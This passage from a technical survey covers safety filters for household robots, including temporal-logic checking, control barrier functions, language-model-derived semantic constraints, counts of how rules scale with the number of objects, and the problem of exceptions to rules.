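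An alternative called progression rewrites the formula after each step to contain only what the robot still has to do, so it needs no automaton built in advance. Once the robot has moved the papers, for example, nothing remains of the paper rule. Progression handled 3,535 cases, and running both methods in parallel handled 3,577. On formulas that both could process, automata were about twice as fast. These cases were business processes, but the result shows that a monitor can detect conflicts between rules without a large merged automaton.

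### Evaluating household agents with SENTINEL

SENTINEL, which Zhan and colleagues first published in October 2025, uses temporal logic to test household agents. Each rule starts as a template about a kind of object, for example "if a dangerous appliance is on, it must eventually be turned off". A program fills in the template with the objects in the scene, producing one formula for the stove and another for the washing machine.

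The tests have three levels. First, a model translates English safety rules into LTL, and a program checks whether each formula is logically equivalent to the correct one. Next, the model writes a plan, and the program checks it against the rules. Finally, the model's actions run in a simulator with more physical detail, and the program checks what happened. A later version of the paper includes newer models:

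| Model | Correct translations | Safe and successful plans | Safe and successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek V3.1 did best of the models tested on translation and planning, but it rarely completed a simulated run safely. Some of this drop may come from the change of simulator and tasks between the second and third levels. Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5, working from text alone, safely completed 51.4% of short runs and 3.7% of long ones.

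Rules about order were easier to translate. GPT-5 translated 99.3% of them correctly, but only 36.7% of the rules about forbidden states. Much of the difficulty came from conditional bans, such as keeping paper away from the stove while the stove is on. Zhan and colleagues found that models sometimes interpreted an ordering rule correctly but still wrote a plan that broke it.

Claude Opus 4.7's rate of safe and successful runs rose by 14.6 percentage points when it received examples of its violations from the formal checks and could revise its work up to three times. Feedback from a language model acting as judge raised the rate by 8.5 points. That judge failed to identify the hazard correctly in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. The comparison somewhat favours SENTINEL, because its formulas both supplied the feedback and defined which runs were safe.

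SENTINEL can check hundreds of rules quickly because it evaluates them without merging them into one automaton. Checking a set of recorded runs took about 0.24 seconds with 100 rules and 1.07 seconds with 500. But SENTINEL checks only the runs it has sampled, so it can miss violations and cannot guarantee that the rules always hold.

Some failures happened between the steps of a reasonable plan. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle to a shelf or counter without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful. In one, the robot carried the lit candle past a towel on its way to the right place. Zhan and colleagues added a check that put the candle out whenever a flammable object came into view, but it failed in most tasks. The towel was often outside the camera's view, and the check did not address other dangers, such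 as the robot's hand hitting an object.

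## Rules about space and motion

A filter needs rules about positions and speeds to stop a robot from carrying a lit candle past a towel. Control engineers already write collision rules this way. The same mathematics can turn "never carry the mug of water above the laptop" into a limit on how fast the mug may move in each direction.

### From a rule to a speed limit

The first step is to define the forbidden region, which here is the column of air above the laptop. The next is to choose a barrier function h(x), where x is the robot's state, such as the angles of its joints. A program can calculate the mug's position from those angles. The function is positive when the mug is outside the column, zero at the edge and negative inside. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set.

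The simplest choice for h is the distance from the mug to the edge of the column. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, uses a similar function to keep a drone away from round obstacles:

`h(p) = ‖p − c‖² − d²`

Here p is the drone's position, c is the centre of the obstacle, and d is the smallest distance allowed between them.

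It isn't enough to check that h is positive now, because the mug could be a centimetre from the edge and moving fast. The filter therefore limits how quickly h may fall:

`dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)`

The designer picks the positive number α. The mug may approach quickly when it is far from the edge, where h is large, but at the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. If this condition always holds, h never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt). That bound is always positive for a mug that starts outside the column, so the mug stays outside.

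When the planner proposes a command, the filter looks for the nearest one that satisfies every constraint:

```
choose u to minimise   ‖u − u_planner‖²
subject to             dh_i/dt ≥ −α_i · h_i(x)   for each constraint i
                       u within the motors' limits
```

The filter solves a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds. If the planner's command already satisfies every constraint, the filter passes it unchanged.

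Suppose the mug moves along a straight line towards the laptop, and the command u is its speed in that direction. Let h be the distance to the edge of the column. Moving at speed u reduces h at the same rate, so dh/dt = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ α·h. With α set to 2 per second and a planner that always asks for 0.60 metres per second, the filter gives these results:

| Distance to the edge | Highest speed allowed | Command after filtering |
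|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.80 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0 cm | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The mug slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the edge. The filter always lets the mug back away, since a negative u satisfies the condition anywhere outside the column. A smaller α lowers the speed limit at any given distance. With α at 0.5, the limit at 20 cm would be 0.10 metres per second.

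In two or three dimensions, the filter changes only the part of the movement that points towards the forbidden region. A mug moving diagonally towards the laptop slows in the laptop's direction but keeps its sideways speed, so it can slide along the edge of the region and perhaps get around it.

Arms and drones have inertia, so they can't change speed instantly. For a drone whose commands are accelerations, Rahmadiansah adds a second condition that limits its speed towards an obstacle while it still has room to brake. In simulation, the unfiltered drone came as much as 1.59 metres inside the required clearance. The filtered drone kept the clearance, but at times with a millimetre or less to spare. A filter that lets the robot go right up to the boundary depends on the boundary being in the right place. If the camera misplaced the laptop's edge by two centimetres, the mug could end up over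 the keyboard with h still positive.

The proof that the drone stays safe also requires that the drone start in a safe state, that it know where every relevant obstacle is, and that the quadratic program have a solution at every moment. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a crowded room.

### Adding common sense to the geometry

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter for a robot arm that enforces semantic constraints as well as collision rules. In its main example, the filter stops the arm from moving a cup of water over a laptop but lets it move a dry sponge there.

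The robot first takes about 50 to 200 images of the scene with a camera that also measures depth. A program separates the objects, turns each into a cloud of 3D points and labels it from a fixed list of categories. A language model, GPT-4o, then receives the label of the object in the gripper and the label of an object in the scene. Its answers fill in three kinds of constraint:

- Unsafe pairs of an object and a relation, such as (laptop, above).
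- Objects that the arm should approach with caution.
- Whether the arm may tilt the held object freely.

When a robot arm carries a cup of water near a laptop, the rules forbid it from moving the cup over the laptop, a constraint written as (laptop, above). They also require caution near the laptop and restrict rotation. If the arm is carrying a dry sponge instead, it may move over the laptop and turn freely.

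The researchers defined 12 spatial relations by hand, including "above", "under" and "around", and wrote a procedure that turns each into a region, so the language model doesn't design any geometry. For "above", the program copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy out of the robot's reach, and fits a smooth, box-like shape around both sets of points. The space inside that shape is the forbidden column. The program can fit separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen so the column follows the laptop more closely.

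The filter applies caution by changing α, which limits the rate of approach. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues cut the permitted rate by three quarters, and the arm slowed down earlier. The tilt limit is weaker than the other constraints because it is a penalty added to the quantity that the filter minimises, so the filter can allow some tilt to avoid departing far from the planner's command. The researchers used a penalty to make the optimisation less likely to have no solution. The median rotation speed was about 75% lower with a cup of water than with a sponge, but the filter does not guarantee that the water stays in the cup.

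Brunke and colleagues used a language model because the constraints depend on both the held object and the scene, and specifying them by hand "would be tedious". They don't claim it would be impossible. Their design suggests that the tedious part is listing the unsafe pairs, since the list changes whenever the robot picks up something else. Twelve hand-written relations were enough for every scene they tried, but a person would still need to write a new one for any hazard that doesn't fit those twelve.

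### How well the semantic filter worked

In the main experiment, a person steered the arm remotely through three tabletop scenes while it held various objects or nothing. The researchers recorded 40 trajectories for each method and measured the share of time in which the arm broke at least one constraint. These are five of the eight cases:

| Held object | Scene | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
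|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

A collision filter is enough for the sponge but does little for the water or the candle. The language model also produced a constraint for carrying water among books, a hazard similar to water on papers, which the original desk rule missed.

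Like the Safety Chip's perfect scores, the zeros in the last column show only that the filter enforced its own list of constraints. In a separate test of whether the list was right, the researchers wrote down more than 50 correct constraints and compared them with GPT-4o's answers. When asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. When asked about one pair at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct.

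The second method therefore missed almost nothing on the list, but about four in ten of its constraints were unnecessary. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well on this dataset. A newer model would probably propose fewer unnecessary constraints. An unnecessary constraint matters little when there are few objects on a table, but in a crowded scene each one closes off space that the arm could have used.

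Brunke and colleagues also tested a table with 17 objects, where the robot moved much less freely with a cup of water than with a sponge. They give no success rates for this test. The version published in 2025 adds a kitchen, where learned planners tried actions such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, placing a spray can on a stove and carrying a fork near a power strip. The semantic filter prevented the unsafe placements, while a filter that checked only for collisions allowed them.

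In a small study, people steering the arm to move a bottle worked faster with the filter, completing 132 transports an hour compared with 120 without it. Without the filter, they broke a constraint 5% of the time.

### What more objects do to the constraints

Every unsafe pair adds an inequality constraint to the quadratic program, and so does every object that the arm could hit. On a humanoid, the number of constraints also depends on the robot's body. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) represents a Unitree G1 robot as 19 spheres and uses one constraint for each pair of sphere and obstacle. Five obstacles therefore give 95 constraints, ten give 190 and fifty give 950. Another 29 constraints keep the robot from hitting itself.

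A computer can handle this kind of growth, and a filter can ignore distant obstacles, as Rahmadiansah's does. A more serious problem is that constraints can contradict each other. Chen and colleagues describe a robot's hand between two parallel shelves that are closer together than the safety margins allow. The upper shelf's constraint requires the hand to move down, and the lower shelf's requires it to move up. No command can satisfy both, although the hand could get out safely by sliding sideways through the opening. In other cases there is no safe way out, for instance when something moves towards a robot that is already hemmed in.

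Suppose the papers are to the left of the mug and the laptop is to its right, with a forbidden column above each. If both edges are 5 cm away and α is 2, the mug may move in either direction at up to 0.10 metres per second. If a new camera image then makes the filter extend both columns 10 cm toward the mug, the mug will be 5 cm inside each. The laptop constraint will require it to move left at 0.10 metres per second or more, and the papers constraint will require it to move right at least as fast, so the quadratic program will have no solution.

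Before the update, the program had a solution, because the mug could have stayed still. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) states that, for robots that take speed commands, standing still satisfies all the constraints as long as every h is zero or more. Adding fixed objects to the room therefore can't make the program unsolvable for such a robot if it starts outside every forbidden region and the regions don't change. The added objects can only leave the robot less room to move, until standing still is the only option. Contradictions come from objects that move, regions that the filter redraws, and robots that can't stop in time.

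When there is no solution, the filter needs a fallback. Chen and colleagues tested the simplest one, passing the planner's command through, and the robot hit obstacles. Their own method first calculates the smallest total relaxation of the constraints that allows a solution, then finds the command nearest the planner's under the relaxed constraints. This worked much better in simulation and prevented collisions when a person steered a real G1 with both arms inside a cabinet. But the researchers acknowledge that once the filter relaxes a constraint, they can't guarantee a limit on the violation, so the safety guarantee no longer holds. On the desk, a relaxed constraint could let a mug pass slightly over the keyboard. The method can give some constraints more weight than others, which could protect the laptop more than the papers, but Chen and colleagues weighted them all equally.

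In their simulations, the program had no solution more often when there were more obstacles, when the obstacles moved and when the robot's base was fixed in place. By contrast, adding obstacles did not steadily lower the success rate in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, İdikut and colleagues, 2026), which tested a simulated drone in 300 random layouts. The drone reached its goal in 88 of 100 trials with 12 obstacles, 84 with 20 and 89 with 28, and it never collided. In every failure, it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there because the planner kept commanding it to move forward and the filter kept blocking the command.

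More than doubling the number of obstacles made no clear difference to the drone, so whether a filter fails depends on the free space as well as the count. Liu and colleagues discarded layouts with no clear path to the goal, and their obstacles were at most 60 cm across in a wide flight volume. The filter was also given their exact positions. A semantic rule forbids more space per object than a collision rule does, because it covers the air above a laptop as well as the laptop. Ten laptops and books on a desk could leave an arm almost no route for carrying a mug of water, even though the same arm could reach everywhere with a sponge.

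### When the robot can't finish

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, tested a wheeled robot and distinguished two ways a safety system can keep it from finishing a task. The user gives an instruction such as "don't go beneath the table" or "move slowly near the sofa". GPT-4o converts the instruction into a short record of the constraint type, the object, the distance to keep and the speed limits. A camera system finds the object, and the filter simulates possible movements a short way ahead. If the planner's command would bring the robot too close to violating the constraint, the filter substitutes a safer command.

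The researchers ran each instruction five times in simulated homes, gardens and other places, with a limit of 35 seconds per run. A run counted as a perception timeout if the system drew the unsafe zone so wide that it blocked the route. A run counted as a filter timeout if the filter kept overriding the planner even though a safe path existed.

| Type of rule | Reached the goal safely | Obeyed the instruction | Perception timeout | Filter timeout |
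|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 92% | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| Keep a distance | 80% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow down near something | 90% | 93% | 3% | 0% |
| Two rules combined | 73% | 93% | 13% | 7% |
| Vague warnings | 60% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The vague warnings were "be extra careful near stairs" and "fruits can fall from the trees". The robot never disobeyed them, but it failed to finish four of the 10 runs. Combining two rules, tested in 15 runs, also lowered the completion rate compared with most single rules. With so few runs, these differences could partly be chance, but they fit the expectation that each added constraint leaves the robot less room.

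Drawing the zones more accurately prevented many timeouts. An earlier method that Feng and colleagues used for comparison tended to mark too large an area around each object. With rules about places to avoid, such as rugs or a swimming pool, it had perception timeouts in 45% of runs, compared with 5% for the new method. In a real, cluttered office, the user told the robot not to go under a standing desk. Given the same rule, the earlier method closed off so much of the floor that the robot ran out of time, while with the new method the robot found a way round.

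### Enforcing only what matters

One remedy for a robot immobilised by too many constraints is to switch off those that don't apply. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, do this for humanoids controlled by a motion generator, a model that turns a phrase such as "throw a forward punch" into a whole-body movement. Punching a training bag and punching a person involve nearly the same movement, so a filter can't distinguish safe punches from dangerous ones without information about what is in the scene.

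CSF has six rules, four against violence towards people, one to protect children and one to protect animals. A rule becomes active if the command resembles a harmful one or if the camera detects someone the rule protects. If no rule is active, the filter does not change the movement.

Brunke's barrier function measures distance in the room, but the one here, h, measures the kind of movement. For each rule, the motion generator produces an example of the harmful movement and a safe alternative. The difference between them defines a direction, and h falls as the proposed movement shifts from the safe example towards the harmful one. All active rules share one safe example that satisfies them all, so the filter can always shift the proposed movement towards it, and the quadratic program always has a solution.

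CSF was tested on four motion generators with 2,688 short clips, half of them filtered. Filtering reduced dangerous movements to a tenth of the unfiltered rate on three generators and to a fifth on the fourth. Between 88% and 100% of harmless movements either stayed essentially unchanged or moved closer to the safe version of the same action. Solving for one to six active rules took at most 0.18 milliseconds, but producing the example movements made one generator almost five times slower.

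CSF selected the right rules in every unsafe case of this benchmark, but the researchers supplied the list of people and objects in each scene. On a real G1, the system used a camera and blocked a punch at a pillar when a person was also in view. This is sensible for punches, but people are usually around in a home, so rules that protect them would be active most of the time. A kitchen full of hazards would also keep many household rules active.

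*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of constraints in another way. Its system, CORE, is for robots that move across a floor. A VLM uses the camera image to choose rules based on four spatial operators: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. It might mark the floor as safe to drive on, the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, and the gap between traffic cones as closed.

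CORE then merges all these areas into one map of safe and unsafe floor, and h is the distance to the nearest edge of the safe part. The quadratic program has one safety constraint, however many signs and cones there are. A robot inside the safe area can always satisfy it by stopping. This assumes that a map update never suddenly marks the robot's own position as unsafe. The position of the mug between the laptop and the papers did suddenly become unsafe.

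In 60 simulated trials, half of the tasks led the robot into danger and half were harmless. A trial succeeded if the robot avoided the danger or completed the harmless task.

| Filter | Success overall | Success on unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| General rules written in advance by a language model | 55.0% | 16.6% |
| Collision avoidance only | 50.0% | 0% |

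All four filters enforced their constraints the same way, so the differences in their results come from the information each one had. Correct rules written in advance worked slightly better than CORE. The general rules did badly because the language model wrote them without seeing the buildings, and they caught only obvious cases such as prominent warning signs. This is evidence against relying on general rules in unfamiliar places, but not against rules written for a place that someone has inspected.

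On a real four-legged Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials. Most of the failures happened because it put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object. CORE is also slow to detect new hazards because the VLM takes about four seconds to analyse an image. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers two metres in that time. In simulation, some failures occurred because the VLM detected the danger too late for the robot to stop.

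Neither CSF nor CORE could protect the laptop in its current form. CSF's rules cover how the robot's body moves, but not where the robot is in the room. CORE's map is flat and none of its four operators means "above", so distinguishing a mug held over the keyboard from one held beside it at the same height would require a different kind of map.

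## What grows as objects and relations are added

Lu and colleagues warn of a combinatorial explosion in crowded rooms without counting what explodes. It could be any of these:

- the rules that people must write
- the ground cases that a computer must check, where a ground case is one action combined with particular objects and one relation between them
- the exceptions that each rule needs
- the ways in which rules interfere with each other

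The number of ground cases rises steeply as objects are added, but a computer can process them. The number of rules depends much less on the number of objects. Exceptions and interference are harder to control, and there can be many of both even in a nearly empty room.

### Counting ground cases

Suppose a robot has 10 actions and its filter tests 5 relations, such as "above" and "inside". Order matters, since a mug of water above a laptop is a hazard and a laptop above a mug usually isn't. A scene with n objects has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which gives this many ground cases:

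`10 × 5 × n(n − 1)`

With 10 objects there are 4,500 cases, and with 50 objects there are 122,500. A 51st object would add another 5,000.

Some hazards involve three objects, as when the robot pours from a mug into a full plant pot that stands above a power strip. If the filter also tests five relations among three objects, the formula for those cases has another factor, (n − 2). These tests add 36,000 cases for 10 objects and 5.88 million for 50.

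Real rooms contain closer to 50 objects than 10. Yadav, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset*, labelled the contents of 216 scanned buildings, mostly homes, and found an average of 46 objects per room, or about 35 without walls, doors and things the annotators marked as unknown. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LIVIN*, made virtual copies of 30 lived-in homes and the belongings in them. They counted 12,808 objects in 319 rooms, or about 40 per room and 427 per home.

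| Objects | Ground cases with two objects | Ground cases with three objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| 40 (average room in LIVIN) | 78,000 | 2.96 million |
| 50 | 122,500 | 5.88 million |
| 427 (average home in LIVIN) | 9.1 million | 3.9 billion |

These counts depend on how finely people label a room. Yadav and colleagues report that annotators of an older collection of scans, *Matterport3D* (2017), tended to merge the things on a nightstand with the nightstand. The average was only about 25 objects per room. A filter that did the same would not treat a bottle of pills on the nightstand as a separate object.

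Simulated rooms are often emptier than real ones. ProcTHOR, a program that generates virtual homes, puts about 18 objects in a room, according to Xu and colleagues. Such a room has about a fifth as many pairs of objects as a room in LIVIN, so it is an easier test for a filter than a real home would be.

### Why a filter doesn't have to list whole scenes

The numbers in the table grow polynomially, with the square or the cube of the number of objects, but the number of possible scenes grows exponentially. The average kitchen in LIVIN has 7.7 objects with moving parts, such as cupboards and drawers. Eight such objects, each either open or shut, have 256 possible combinations, and each additional object doubles the total.

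Relations greatly increase the number of combinations. Ten objects and 5 relations give 450 statements such as "the mug is above the laptop". Each can be true or false, so there are 2⁴⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹³⁵. With 50 objects and the same relations, the number of combinations has 3,688 digits. Most are physically impossible, since a mug can't be above a laptop and under it at once, but there are still far too many possible ones to list.

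A filter doesn't need to list every possible scene, because it checks only the one in front of the robot. The desk rule involves two objects, the container and the device below it, and applies however the other 48 are arranged. A list of dangerous scenes would have to repeat the same hazard for every position of the houseplant.

The exponent in the count is therefore the number of objects a rule mentions. In a scene with n objects, a rule about two objects has on the order of n² cases, and a rule about three has on the order of n³. The count would grow exponentially again if a hazard could depend on groups of objects of any size.

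Some household hazards depend on many objects at once but can still be checked with one rule. Whether appliances overload a power strip depends on their total power, so a rule can add up the watts and compare the sum with the strip's limit, without listing all 1,024 combinations of ten appliances. The same approach works for the weight on a shelf. It fails only when a hazard depends on many objects and nobody can reduce it to a total or some other simple summary.

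### How long checking takes

In the household tests of AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues found that evaluating a triggered rule's predicates took an average of 1.11 milliseconds, and reading in a rule took 1.42 milliseconds. These delays were negligible compared with the robot's whole run, which took 9.82 seconds on average.

Those predicates did fairly simple work, such as looking up the pouring target in a stored list. If a filter took 1.11 milliseconds for each of the 122,500 two-object cases in a scene with 50 objects, it would need more than two minutes before each action.

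The filter can skip nearly all of the cases. When the planner proposes pouring from the mug, the action and one of the objects are already fixed. That leaves 49 other objects and 5 relations, or 245 cases, which would take about 0.27 seconds to check at the same speed. The desk rule uses only the relation "above", so it has 49 cases and would take 0.05 seconds. In practice the check should be much faster, because comparing facts already in memory takes a computer far less than a millisecond.

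When the action and one object are fixed, the work of checking a two-object rule grows in proportion to the number of objects. Three-object rules require more work, up to 11,760 cases for 50 objects, but this is still a small amount. These estimates assume that the filter already has its facts. Extracting 245 facts from a camera image takes longer than checking the rules and introduces errors.

### How many rules people must write

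A second laptop in a scene adds thousands of ground cases but no new property-level rules. In Wang and colleagues' household tests, 12 rules covered 250 hazardous cases, an average of about 21 each. The pouring rule alone stopped 96 of them.

The number of cases per rule varied a lot between kinds of agent. For programs that write code, 25 rules covered 750 cases, or 30 per rule. For self-driving cars, 6 rules covered 8 cases, because the test included only one or two ways of breaking each traffic law. A few rules can cover many hazards when the hazards resemble each other, as in a test collection with dozens of variations on pouring water over something. Wang and colleagues note that the code agents would still need more rules for new risks, since these often have features of their own. The household figure shows how well 12 rules covered one list of hazards, and a real home could contain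 hazards unlike any on the list.

Lu and colleagues' work suggests that the number of general principles is manageable. To train their model, they drew up 33 safety principles in 7 categories, based on workplace safety guidance and earlier research on robots. They also used these principles to classify the hazards in their collection of 10,257 unsafe scenes. The principles are written in ordinary language, and a VLM applies them to an image. Lu and colleagues consider it impractical, however, to write by hand all the predicates that a program would need to do the same job.

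That job depends on the number of kinds of object more than on the number of objects. Kinds increase too, but more slowly. These are Yadav and colleagues' figures:

| | Objects | Kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Average room | 46 | 20 |
| Average building | 660 | 106 |
| All 216 buildings | 142,646 | 1,625 |

Going from one building to 216 multiplies the number of objects by 216 and the number of kinds by 15. The true number of kinds is somewhat lower than 1,625, because annotators chose their own labels and some are synonyms. *Matterport3D* collected a similar number of labels, 1,659, for only 50,811 objects, and later merged them into 40 broad categories.

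Suppose the rules use 20 properties, such as "electronic", "flammable" and "sharp". Someone would have to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,625 kinds of object, or 32,500 questions in all. At five seconds each, that would take about 45 hours. By comparison, Yadav's team spent more than 14,200 hours labelling the individual objects in the 216 buildings.

This estimate is optimistic, because many properties vary within a kind. Vases can be glass or plastic, and a mug can be full at breakfast and empty by noon. A table of kinds can't record these differences, so the filter has to judge each object individually. The table also needs a new row whenever owners buy a kind of object it doesn't include.

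Adding a new property takes more thought than adding a new kind of object. With 20 properties there are 400 ordered pairs, counting pairs of the same property, and each could matter for any of 10 actions and 5 relations, which makes 20,000 possible property-level rules. Nearly all would be pointless, and a research team may write down very few, as with the 41 hazard causes in CAPSafe. But adding the property "contains a lithium battery" creates 2,050 new combinations, and someone has to think of the few that are dangerous, such as putting a cordless drill on a hot stove.

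### Exceptions to a rule

Even with a fixed set of objects and properties, it isn't clear how many conditions each rule needs. John McCarthy ran into this when he tried to express common sense in logic, and in *Circumscription* (1980) he calls it the qualification problem. You can cross a river in a rowboat if the oars and rowlocks are there, aren't broken and fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule "almost impossible to apply", and people can still think of others.

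*Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, illustrates this with a puzzle about crossing a river in a small boat. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who proposes a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the dunce suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. McCarthy gives up and explains the solution, but the dunce objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

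A safety rule has the same trouble. Take the desk rule in its simpler form, without the condition that the device is switched on:

`block pour(x) if holds_liquid(x) and above(x, y) and electronic(y)`

If an electric kettle counts as electronic, this rule stops the robot from filling it. Fixing that leads to a chain of exceptions:

| Change to the rule | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| Block pouring above electronics | The robot can't fill the kettle (false alarm) |
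| Allow it if the device is made to hold water | The robot overfills the kettle or pours milk into it (miss) |
| Block it again if the device is full or the liquid isn't water | The robot can't descale the kettle (false alarm) |
| Allow descaler if the device isn't full | Someone makes tea before the kettle is rinsed (miss) |

Each exception removes one error and exposes another, and the errors here alternate between false alarms and misses. Fixing the last one requires a temporal rule, because the kettle is safe again only after somebody rinses it. The rule grows from three predicates to seven, and the filter has to ground all of them, including whether a clear liquid is water or descaler. A waterproof phone would start a second chain of exceptions, including one for a cracked screen.

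None of these exceptions depends on how crowded the desk is. All of them apply even to a kettle alone on an empty counter. A crowded room adds exceptions indirectly, because it usually contains more kinds of object, and each kind can have its own.

McCarthy's solution was to leave the list incomplete and write the rule as "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it". The program assumes that nothing prevents it unless the known facts imply otherwise. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this step, because in it a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. With McCarthy's approach, the program withdraws the conclusion that the boat is usable if it learns that the boat leaks.

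This also makes the rules easier to extend. In McCarthy's example of stacking toy blocks, the main rule is that moving a block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it. Separate statements list what can prevent it, such as another block already on top. When someone discovers a new obstacle, they can add one statement without rewriting the main rule.

McCarthy's method makes a long list of exceptions easier to maintain, but it can't supply exceptions nobody has thought of. He notes that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that in real life it should count as a conjecture. In planning, a wrong conjecture often does little harm, as when a traveller walks to the river and finds that the boat has no oars.

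This kind of assumption is riskier in a safety filter. A block-list assumes that pouring is safe unless a rule forbids it, and if that is wrong, the robot can ruin the laptop. An allow-list avoids this risk, but it raises false alarms by blocking safe actions that nobody thought to list.

McCarthy rejects the use of probabilities to dismiss sea monsters as too unlikely. He argues that people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of the strange possibilities, so they never assign those possibilities a probability. A filter that calculates risks has the same limit, because it can only weigh hazards that somebody has represented in it.

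### Rules about actions and rules about states

Some rules multiply because of how people write them. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) describes a robot that carries parts between workstations in a demonstration factory. The robot loads and unloads parts with a conveyor belt on its top. People work in the same space, so the belt must never run while the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, where it could drop a part.

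In an earlier version of their planning system, engineers had to express this with reaction rules, which say what the robot must or must not do in a given situation:

- In the corridor or at the charger with the belt off, don't load or unload a part.
- With the belt on, don't move to x.
- In the corridor or at the charger with the belt on, stop the belt.

Engineers have to extend the first rule whenever they give the robot a new action that could start the belt. They also need a copy of the second rule for every destination x that could leave the robot in the corridor or at the charger. The number of rules rises with the number of places and actions, even though the hazard stays the same.

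Vermaelen and Holvoet replace all of them with one state rule, which describes the condition that must hold and doesn't mention any action:

`if the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, the belt is off`

The system works out for itself which actions could break it. It allows an action only if every possible outcome satisfies the state rules:

`allowed(a, s) if every outcome of action a in state s satisfies all state rules`

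In one test state, the robot is at a workstation with the belt running and has to go elsewhere. The system makes it stop the belt before driving off, because if it did both at once, it might reach the corridor before the belt stopped. An engineer writing reaction rules could easily overlook this possibility.

Replacing reaction rules with state rules would also help at home. Water can reach a laptop when the robot pours, wipes with a wet cloth, knocks over a vase or puts down a mug that is too full. The rule "no electronic device is ever wet" covers all of these. With 10 actions and 20 hazards, engineers might need up to 200 reaction rules, one for each combination. They would need 20 state rules, plus a description of what each action does.

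The method requires engineers to write those descriptions. For every action, Vermaelen and Holvoet specify the intended outcome and any others that could realistically happen. Loading a part should leave the belt running and the part on board, but an oddly shaped part may get stuck while the belt keeps running, or a heavy one may jam the belt. If engineers leave out an outcome, the system can't guarantee safety when it occurs. Vermaelen and Holvoet list only one outcome for stopping the belt, so their system assumes that stopping never fails.

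In a home, the engineers would need to predict where water goes. The rule about wet electronics protects the laptop from an overfilled plant pot only if the description of pouring includes the overflow and how far it spreads. This is the qualification problem again, nearly in its original form, because McCarthy asked when an action has its intended effect. State rules shorten the list of rules, but the descriptions of actions become open-ended instead.

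Including every conceivable outcome would make the filter too restrictive. In an example from Vermaelen and Holvoet, a robot on a five-by-five grid may drift sideways when it moves, and there is danger all along the outer edge. In many squares no move is certain to be safe, so the robot has no permitted action. Similarly, if the description of carrying a mug includes dropping it and splashing everything within a metre, the robot can't take water near a desk with a laptop on it.

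With state rules, engineers write fewer rules because the program generates the individual cases, but the computer does no less work. The solver for the factory robot started with 518 constraints and ended with 5,266, slightly more than with reaction rules.

### Rules that interfere with each other

Each new rule might conflict with an existing one. The 12 household rules in AgentSpec form 66 pairs, and 41 rules, one for each hazard cause in CAPSafe, would form 820. Checking every pair would still miss some conflicts. For example, a robot that has just taken a hot pan off the stove might have one rule against putting hot pans on the wooden counter, another against leaving them on the floor, and a third against holding them while a child is nearby. If a child is nearby, the robot can follow any two of these rules but not all three. Forty-one rules form 10,660 groups of three, and conflicts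 can involve larger groups too.

The alternative is to search for situations where no action is allowed. Before the robot starts work, Vermaelen and Holvoet's system looks for a safe action in every possible state and reports any state that has none. The factory robot model has four locations, two battery levels, a belt that is on or off, and a load that is present or absent, which makes 32 states. Solving them took two to three seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. A larger model with 2,688 states took about 75 seconds.

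A filter checks one scene at a time, but proving in advance that the rules never trap the robot can mean covering every possible scene, and the number of scenes grows exponentially. A room with 50 objects, each with a single yes-or-no property, has about 10¹⁵ states. At the speed of the larger test, about 36 states per second, searching them all would take roughly a million years. Engineers can shrink the problem by grouping similar states or by checking unrelated rules separately, as with automata for temporal rules. Otherwise they have to accept that some conflicts will appear only in use, and give the robot a safe fallback for them.

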